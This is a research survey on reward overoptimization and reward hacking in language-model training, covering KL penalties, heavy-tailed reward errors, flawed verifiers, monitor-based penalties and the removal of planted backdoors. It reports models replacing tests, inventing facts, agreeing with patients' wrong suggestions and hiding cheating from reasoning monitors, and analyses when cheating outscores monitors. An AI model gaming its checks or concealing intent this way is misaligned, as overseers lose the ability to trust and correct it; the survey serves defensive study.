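When one response scores 2 points more than another, its likelihood relative to the other increases by a factor of about 7 with $\beta = 1$ and about 55 with $\beta = 0.5$. The increase is the same whether the response is 2 points better or the reward model overrates it by 2 points. The penalty works only if the reward model is mostly right about the responses the language model can reach within the limit.

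### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a model moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked its responses with the gold model.

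They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score wins. This moves the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The other way was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

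where $a$ and $b$ are positive and differ between the two methods. In the best-of-$n$ curve with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, true reward peaks at $d = 5$ and is back at zero by $d = 10$:

| $d$ | KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 |

The proxy score keeps rising the whole time, so developers who watch only that score see steady progress. These values of $a$ and $b$ show the shape of the curve, not its real scale, since reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-$n$ would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. The largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a $d$ of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using only data up to 1,000 responses, and it predicted the larger experiment well.

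The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-$n$. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL to achieve the same improvement. A limit that suits one method can therefore be badly wrong for the other.

Larger reward models did better, with $b$ falling smoothly and roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In the example, halving $b$ to 0.05 moves the peak from $d = 5$ to $d = 10$ and doubles its height. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even large reward models were barely better than chance.

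A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. This is some evidence against the expectation that a more capable model will always exploit a flawed proxy sooner. However, it comes from only two model sizes, and Gao and colleagues did not think either model could deliberately manipulate the reward model.

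The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Training settled closer to the starting model, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early can still matter a great deal. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that, with an ordinary reward model, the trained language model won 40.2% of its comparisons with the penalty, at a KL divergence of 9.2, and 7.2% without it, at a divergence of 192.6.

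### When a small KL divergence is no protection

A low KL divergence guarantees little if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the sum of true value and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. They prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no more true value than the starting model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

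The proof uses a model that behaves as before except that, with probability $c/t$, it gives a response that the reward model overrates by about $t$. This adds about $c$ to the average proxy reward, whatever the size of $t$. To see how far this moves the model from its starting point, let $c = 10$ and compare two reward models. The starting model produces an error of size $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the first (a heavy tail) and $e^{-t}$ under the second (a light tail).

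| Size of error, $t$ | Frequency after training | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Every row adds 10 points of proxy reward. With the heavy tail, the distance the model must move to get this gain shrinks almost to zero as the error gets larger, because huge errors were not very rare to begin with and the model needs to produce them only occasionally. True value hardly changes, since 99,999 responses in 100,000 are the same as before. With the light tail, the distance stays close to 10, so a limit of 1 prevents the model from gaining reward this way.

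For the penalty to deliver real improvement, the error must also be independent of true value. Suppose it is, and both follow normal distributions (which have light tails) with an average of 0 and the same spread. A response that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected true value of 4. If the error is three times as spread out, the expected true value is only a tenth of the score, but it still rises as the score rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that when both are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit.

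This doesn't fit the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, unless their reward models had heavy-tailed errors or errors that depended on true value. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the best string in 1% of responses would have required about 13 units of KL and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

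They therefore think that the errors depend on true value, perhaps because the features that inflate a response's score also make the response worse. Errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. If the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly but mediocre ones erratically, the highest scores will go to mediocre responses that it happens to overrate.

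The theorem about heavy tails proves only that bad policies exist within the limit. Kwa and colleagues think that training with the ordinary penalty would more probably increase both the reward and the KL divergence, so real improvement would still be possible. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL, because a model that has reached the cap can still make more extreme errors by lowering the quality of its other responses.

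Developers can remove the heavy tail by bounding the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes one method, in which the reward is based on the predicted probability that people would prefer a response to a reference response. This probability cannot exceed 1. Bounding the reward is reasonable when extreme scores are mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a share-trading agent with a bounded reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

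### Other ways to measure distance

KL divergence lets the trick through because it averages the logarithm of the change in probability, and a rare response contributes little to an average. Rényi divergences penalize large changes in probability more heavily. The version of order 2 is

$$\log \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

In the heavy-tailed example, this gives penalties of 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4 for the three rows, so the penalty rises with the size of the error instead of falling.

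Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made the proxy scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers as high as 10, which keeps the ranking of responses but lets extreme scores dominate. A stronger reward model then scored the results. Those scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. The heavy tails were artificial, and Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so current reward models may not have the problem this method addresses.

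Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that for many agents the usual penalty also measures the wrong thing. It compares the actions that two policies choose in each situation, but small differences in action can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent can give slightly less insulin at each step, staying close to normal treatment each time, until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit how much the agent can change which states it visits, or which combinations of states and actions occur.

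They measure this change with $\chi^2$ divergence, which is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2, and prove a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the starting policy's behaviour. If training raises the proxy reward by $g$ standard deviations, true reward rises by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\Bigl(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr)$$

standard deviations. With $r = 0.8$, $g = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the guaranteed gain is 0.5. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the agent may have become worse. Designers can estimate the correlation from a sample of ordinary behaviour, without knowing the true reward of every strange plan the agent might find.

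The table gives the true reward in four of their tests, using the best penalty weight found for each method. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Starting policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | $\chi^2$ limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
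| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Each limit prevented the disaster in every task. The KL limit on actions produced almost no improvement in the epidemic and glucose tasks, but the limit on states and actions recovered most of the possible gain for glucose. Choosing the best penalty weight required the true reward, which designers would not normally have.

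When a chatbot answers a single prompt, its actions don't lead it into new situations, so limits on actions and limits on states are equivalent, and only the choice between KL and $\chi^2$ matters. The difference between those two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Limits on visited states should matter more for language models that use tools over many steps. The last cell is empty because the large reward model that served as the chatbot's true reward could be hacked, which is a reason for caution about all the experiments that use one reward model to judge another.

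### Several reward models, and stopping in time

Another approach is to use several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random starting points. The reward was either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They also ran tests with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate human annotators, who often disagree.

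In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, both methods eliminated the decline in true reward. Averaging the models' scores did not eliminate it when labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can raise the average. In reinforcement learning, using the five models reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

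*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. The study used human preferences where Coste and colleagues had used labels from a gold model. It also compared reward models that differed only in their final training with ones that had been pretrained separately, pretraining being the initial training on a large body of text. In one summarization test, a single reward model led to an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting model. Five reward models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and five pretrained separately raised it to 90%.

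Even the more varied group of reward models shared some mistakes. When trained to be helpful, the language model began to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All five reward models gave high scores to these changes. They were wrong in the same direction on outputs far from their training examples, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

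Developers can also stop training before true reward begins to fall, if they know when that is. In the curve with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, stopping at $d = 3$ or $d = 7$ instead of $d = 5$ loses 16% of the possible gain. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule in small simulated environments. The rule prevented a decline in every case, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment.

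Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons as the language model changes is closer to a repair, because it corrects the proxy on the kinds of output the language model now produces. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the true reward, so four rounds would add twice as much as two. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round.

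### How much movement the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove, in a simplified model, that the best possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, the limit wastes information that people have supplied. If it is much larger, the extra freedom brings no real gain and may do harm. Developers who collect more comparisons should therefore raise the limit only in line with their logarithm.

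They tested the effect of $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the results well, and much better than formulas in which the gain grows in proportion to $M$ or its square root. Under this formula, raising $M$ from 3,000 to 300,000 increases the achievable gain by only about a quarter. In these experiments they chose or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, so the results don't show whether the formula holds when reinforcement learning changes the model.

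### Rewards checked by programs

Much recent training of reasoning models replaces the learned reward with a program that checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. Some developers have also dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two 2025 projects, by Hu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, that successfully trained reasoning models without it. Yu and colleagues argued that developers need not stop a model from moving far from its starting point if the move supports better reasoning.

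This makes sense if the checker is exact. A learned reward model becomes less reliable as responses become less familiar, but a correct proof is correct however unusual it looks. Real checkers make mistakes, though, and accepting wrong answers can do more harm than rejecting correct ones. Suppose a model can solve 60% of its problems honestly. If the checker wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct solutions, solving problems honestly gets a reward of 54% and is still the best strategy. If the checker instead accepts a worthless shortcut on 90% of the problems, training can raise the reward from 60% to 90% while the share of correct answers falls to zero.

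*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this on tasks that had an exact reward for both the answer and the reasons behind it. The researchers built seven faulty checkers, each with an error at one stage, and compared training on them with training on the exact reward. In one comparison of four checkers, damage rose with the size of the error, and it rose 2.3 times as steeply when the checker was too generous as when it was too strict. A developer who has to choose should therefore usually prefer a checker that rejects some good answers over one that accepts some bad ones.

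Training records may not show which kind of checker a developer has. A checker that accepts 80% of answers gives the same rewards whether all of those answers are right or a quarter of them are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that what a developer observes during such training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. They propose auditing some of the answers and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. The improvement is guaranteed only if the correction is stronger than the checker's pull towards errors. A weaker correction may only slow the drift towards accepted errors, even if every audit is right.

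## Penalizing detected cheating during training

A program that checks answers can make mistakes, and sometimes the model can also tamper with it. Suppose a language model has to write code that finds the median of two sorted lists, and it learns from its prompt that a function called "run_tests" will check the result. If the model's answer defines its own "run_tests", that function replaces the real one. If the replacement checks nothing, any code passes, and the model gets full reward without finding the median.

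Reward hacking like this is common in language models, and models that learn it can go on to misbehave in other ways. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures it with coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. *SpecBench* showed the opposite trend, but its tasks, unlike those in *ImpossibleBench*, had honest solutions, which stronger models are better at finding.

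Developers can add a monitor that looks for cheating and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it flags an answer. This leaves the underlying flaw in place, because training still rewards any cheating that the monitor misses.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalized cheating detected by a monitor that read a model's written reasoning. The monitor could detect cheating on coding tasks. But when its verdict counted towards the reward, under strong optimization, the model kept cheating and stopped revealing the intention in its reasoning, so the developers could no longer rely on that reasoning to detect cheating. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, in which models learned to conceal cheating even though training penalized only their final actions.

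### Three tasks with a loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated when such penalties work. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks that each had a loophole. The model wrote no reasoning before its answers.

| Task | What earned reward | How the model could cheat |
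|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the tests |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion | Agree with the patient |
| Biographies | Scores for detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counted double | Invent facts |

The model learned to replace the tests in every unmonitored run on the standard coding problems, although nobody told it to cheat or gave it examples. A small KL penalty during training did not prevent this. In the medical task, the model learned to agree with patients even though a correct answer earned twice as much reward.

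Wong and colleagues used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe that read the model's internal activations. For the coding task, they trained it on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. The other was a judge, a 235-billion-parameter language model that rated each answer from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating. Its instructions described reward hacking in general terms and did not mention the loophole. They set each monitor to flag about 5% of honest answers in a validation set. In the coding task, the model lost 3 points when an answer was flagged, the same number it gained for a correct solution.

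They ran each setting ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. For comparison, they tested the model before training, after training without the loophole, and after training with the loophole but no monitor. They counted a coding run as cheating if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones, or if the model's success rate fell below half its starting level.

The simple penalties failed in most coding runs. The model solved slightly more problems than at the start after training with the judge, and slightly fewer after training with the probe. Both results were well below what the same training achieved without the loophole.

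### Random and systematic errors

The judge had looked adequate beforehand, when it was right on 86% of a set of sample answers, compared with 76% for the probe. To find out how much accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues simulated weaker monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. The simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate.

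A monitor with 90% accuracy can work because it makes cheating a bad bet. A successful cheat earns 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 for passing the tests, but has a 90% chance of losing 3. Around the time cheating usually took hold, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, and this monitor would wrongly penalize a tenth of them. The expected rewards are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{cheating:}&\quad 0.5 + 3 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8\\ \text{trying:}&\quad 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.\end{aligned}$$

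Cheating and trying are worth the same when the monitor is 82.5% accurate. At 70%, cheating is worth 1.4 and trying 0.65, so a monitor with that accuracy should not be enough to stop a model that has found the loophole. The 70% accurate monitor still matched or beat real monitors, which suggests that the real monitors did badly.

The calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch every cheat. The monitor might instead catch every cheat except one kind, which makes up a tenth of the cheats in the test set. It would still catch 90% of the cheats in that set, but a cheat of the kind it misses would earn the full 3.5 points, nearly three times as much as an honest attempt. Training would make such cheats more frequent until they were most of what the model writes, and by then the monitor would catch very little.

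This can happen without a complete blind spot in the monitor, because any kind of cheat that it catches less than 75% of the time is worth more than 1.25 points. The model can't learn to exploit random errors in the same way, since a cheat that escapes once will probably be caught the next time.

In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. (A tripwire loses value in the same way if developers keep adjusting a system until it passes.) The accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. If a developer had kept one of them in reserve as an independent check, it would have been less reliable than its accuracy before training suggested.

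Accuracy measured in advance was also a poor guide to which judge to use. In the tests, the judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were both right about 85% of the time and missed about a third of the cheats. But after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, the model solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though Wong and colleagues tested only four. Letting the judges reason before answering helped one and made another worse.

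### How strongly to intervene

A weak penalty fails because cheating can still earn more than honest work. If an alarm deducts only 1.5 points, a cheat that the monitor is certain to catch still earns 2, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns 1.55 on average. The model can learn to cheat and accept the penalty, as happened when the penalties were small or the monitor rarely raised an alarm.

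Stronger penalties reduced cheating but also rewarded the model more for changes that lowered the monitor's score. Wong and colleagues measured the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward early in training. As this ratio rose, fewer runs cheated, but the probes' scores drifted further from their earlier values. The harshest version subtracted up to 6 points, in proportion to the monitor's score, and in 40% of those runs the model stopped solving problems almost entirely.

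In one run with a very sensitive probe, the penalty stopped all cheating but made the probe worse at detecting it. At the start, the probe flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest, and by the end it flagged almost none. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on known cheats from other runs and found that its detection rate had fallen from 89% before this training to 48% afterwards. A developer looking only at the model's answers would have called the run a success, but if the model had found the loophole later, the probe would probably have missed about half of the cheating.

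A gentler method is to discard flagged answers, so that training neither rewards nor penalizes them. With probes, this completely prevented the drift in scores, though some runs still learned to cheat. It did not help with judges, and it failed in four of ten runs even when the labels were perfect.

The labels were perfect only for successful cheating, in which the model replaced the tests and its code was wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data, so the model was still rewarded for replacing tests. Discarding the successful cheats removed their reward but did not teach the model to avoid them.

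Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in training the monitors themselves in *HACKTRACE*. On coding tasks where the model could edit the tests, they trained some detectors only on cheats that had worked, then gave each detector an attempted cheat and an honest answer to the same problem. These detectors ranked the attempt as more suspicious between 13% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similar detectors trained on all attempts did so at least 95% of the time. A monitor should therefore look for attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed.

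Training on easier problems also reduced cheating. The model could initially solve about 20% of the standard coding problems and 49% of an easier set. Without a monitor, it learned to cheat in all ten runs on the standard problems but in only six of ten on the easier ones, where cheating took hold 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training barely changed the results for the easier set, so the easier problems did more than delay cheating.

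The expected rewards explain part of this. With the 90% monitor, an honest attempt is worth 0.8 points at a 20% success rate, the same as cheating, and 1.67 points at 49%. Without a monitor, cheating has a higher expected reward at either rate, so something else must be involved. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards for correct answers reinforce honest work. A cheating answer's reward also stands out less when many of the answers it is compared with have earned full reward.

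### Monitors built for the task

Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on examples of this particular cheat, taken from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a monitor, there was no cheating and the probe's scores stayed stable. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but its scores drifted down by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, so training was weakening the monitor even though it still worked. Collecting such examples means letting a model cheat first, and repeating a large training run exactly would usually cost too much.

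For the other two tasks, they combined several of their findings. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and used the probes to discard answers instead of penalizing them. In the medical task, the original probe had not reduced cheating. The improved probe reduced it by 22 percentage points and the improved judge by 23, to about the same level as in training without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by about 1 point, while the judge did not lower it.

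In tests, the improved medical probe caught 75% of cheats but also flagged 48% of honest answers. Discarding so much honest work may be acceptable when a model can easily produce more answers, but it would be wasteful for tasks that take hours.

The biography results varied more. In the table, accuracy is the share of claims supported by the opening part of the subject's Wikipedia article, and all scores run from 0 to 1.

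| Biography model | Detail | Accuracy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge stopped large-scale fabrication of facts, but the improved probe hardly affected it. The probe had caught 68% of cheats in advance tests but only about 30% of those that appeared as cheating became established. Even with the improved judge, accuracy was 0.32, compared with 0.49 without the loophole. Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their methods fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance.

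Jiang and colleagues got better results with a monitor built for its task. It read the activations of Qwen3-8B, a slightly larger model, and they had trained it on about 133,000 labelled coding attempts by the same model. A passing answer earned 1 point, and the penalty was the monitor's score multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, the penalty cut the share of passing answers that were cheats from 82–91% to 1–5% and raised honest passes from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.

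Smaller penalty weights worked badly here too. After the standard 120 steps, about 30% of passing answers were still cheats at $\lambda = 1$, and about 81% were at $\lambda = 0.5$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, a model that cannot solve a problem does better by cheating even if the monitor detects every cheat with certainty, because a detected cheat still earns $1 - \lambda$ and an honest failure earns nothing.

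A detector based on word statistics failed even with $\lambda = 10$. At first it ranked cheats as more suspicious than honest answers 96% of the time. By step 240 this had fallen to 14%, and cheats made up 46% of the passing answers in training. The activation monitor, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the cheats. Unlike Wong and colleagues' reserve judges, this independent monitor was useful, perhaps because its input was quite different from that of the detector used in the reward.

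These results are good evidence that a penalty can work, but the conditions were favourable. The longest runs lasted 360 steps. The prompts told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary, which gave it explicit permission to cheat and produced plenty of cheats for the monitor to learn from. Developers who don't know in advance how their model will cheat could not build the same monitor.

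### Cheating that spreads between agents

A penalty changes the reward of the model that cheated, but other agents may still see the cheat. Vaid tested how seeing it affects them in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The models' weights stayed fixed, so none of the effects came from further training. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that only a forbidden cheat could pass. In most experiments, agents could also read a record of other agents' code, which usually showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected.

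Agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone and 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

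Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and it also shows other agents a method that works. Rejecting the cheat withdraws the permission, but other agents can still see the method. Seeing the method may have mattered more in these experiments than it usually would, because every correct solution failed the faulty test. On an ordinary task, agents could also copy code that passed without cheating.

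Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. The effect did not last well, as the rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Agents with only honest work in their record cheated 4% of the time. Developers would therefore probably do better to delete rejected cheats from shared records than to label them, and to start new tasks in new conversations.

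Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. One that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the record showed an accepted cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. The choice of model mattered even more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

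### Closing the loophole

Correcting the faulty test would have removed the agents' reason to cheat. Similarly, a developer could run Wong and colleagues' coding tests where the model's code cannot replace them. This would fix that flaw in the scoring, because trying to replace the tests would then earn no reward, whether or not a monitor noticed the attempt.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies for cheating on an arithmetic puzzle. The model received one file containing the puzzle and another containing the test, and it could solve the puzzle or edit either file to make a wrong answer pass. A simple comparison of the files reveals any tampering. With detection this exact, penalties of 25% to 75% of the reward brought cheating below 20%, and honest performance recovered. Instructions not to touch the tests also reduced cheating, but under the strictest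 version the model produced no correct solutions.

Removing the source of the cheating worked best. Before reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion parameters had learned from about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, and 1.2% of those were cheats. This was enough for it to end up cheating on 96% of puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. They also recommend making test files read-only. A developer who can detect tampering this reliably can usually prevent it, and then has little need for the penalty.

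Protecting the tests does not rule out other ways to cheat. When Jiang and colleagues made their test file read-only, the model could still write code that recognized the test inputs and printed the expected outputs. About 20% of its attempts in the training set were cheats, almost the same share as when it could edit the tests. Writing code that recognizes the tests is another nearest unblocked strategy, although the prompt had explicitly allowed it. Without that permission, and before any reinforcement learning, the model cheated in about 1% of attempts.

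The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi closed loopholes on a much larger scale. In many of its training tasks, a model had to fix a bug in real software, and it sometimes looked up the published fix instead. The company removed traces of the solutions, restricted network access, and had a separate agent search for remaining exploits. Each round exposed more weaknesses, so the company repeated the process until the agent found none. Xiaomi then audited the model's work throughout training to catch new exploits and gave no reward for confirmed cheating.

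Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts for both of Xiaomi's models, the larger of which has about a trillion parameters. This figure excludes any cheating the grader missed, and without a comparison run, the contribution of each measure is unknown. But the company used each exploit it found to improve the tasks, so the method did not depend on a single monitor remaining effective throughout training.

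Removing an exploit is easiest when it is something concrete, such as a leaked solution that developers can delete. In the medical task, the flawed reward gave partial credit for agreeing with the patient. Wong and colleagues had added this partial credit to imitate a biased judge, so they could take it out. A developer whose real judge slightly favors agreeable answers may not know about the bias, and would have to find a better judge to remove it.

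## Corrective training of a model that has learned to misbehave

Developers sometimes find a loophole only after a model has learned to exploit it. They could close the loophole and repeat the training from an earlier copy, but this is expensive, and they may not know which part of the training was responsible. Instead, they usually train the model further, using examples of good behaviour or rewards for it. This may remove the model's tendency to misbehave, but it is only a patch if the misbehaviour stops just in the kinds of situation the extra training covered.

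Tests that resemble the extra training can't show whether it removed the misbehaviour or only suppressed it, because the model would pass in either case. Developers learn more by testing the model in quite different situations, or by training it on something else and checking whether the misbehaviour returns.

### Planted triggers

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. This is called a backdoor. The team then tried to remove it with supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers), reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers try to provoke the bad behaviour and train against whatever they find. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three.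 Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour more effectively.

Reinforcement learning can only discourage behaviour that occurs during training. If the trigger for misbehaviour never appears, the model never misbehaves and there is nothing to penalize. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar weakness, because the model already gives the good answers it is shown for ordinary prompts. Adversarial training should do better, but trainers who don't know the trigger may only penalize misbehaviour on prompts that resemble it. The model can then earn full reward while misbehaving only on the exact trigger.

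A planted backdoor is an imperfect stand-in for a tendency that a model picks up by accident. Hubinger and colleagues taught the models when to misbehave, whereas an accidental tendency probably has vaguer boundaries, so ordinary safety training may correct more of it. But developers who have not planted a trigger don't know where to look for one. The experiment shows that safety training can leave bad behaviour in place, but provides little evidence of how often this happens.

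Later researchers have had more success with behaviour they could identify. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tries to remove backdoors by editing a model's weights, and assumes that the defender knows the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) looks for a way to avoid that assumption. It plants eight backdoors and removes them one at a time to see how each removal affects the rest.

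He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared several kinds of corrective training. They trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint at a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed it. In the table, the cheating rate is the share of questions that a model got right without the hint but answered as the hint suggested with it. Accuracy is measured on questions without hints.

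| Training | GPT-OSS-20B cheating | GPT-OSS-20B accuracy | Qwen3-4B cheating | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Then supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| Then unlearning | 44.7% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% |
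| Then recovery training | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

Unlearning, which pushes the model away from recorded cheats, mostly broke the smaller model. It appeared to stop cheating, but it then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly.

Recovery training is He and colleagues' own method. They recorded the cheating model's answers, cut them off at random points and had the model continue from there, rewarding it for reaching the right answer. The model therefore practised abandoning a cheat it had already begun, which it would rarely do in ordinary training once it had mostly stopped cheating.

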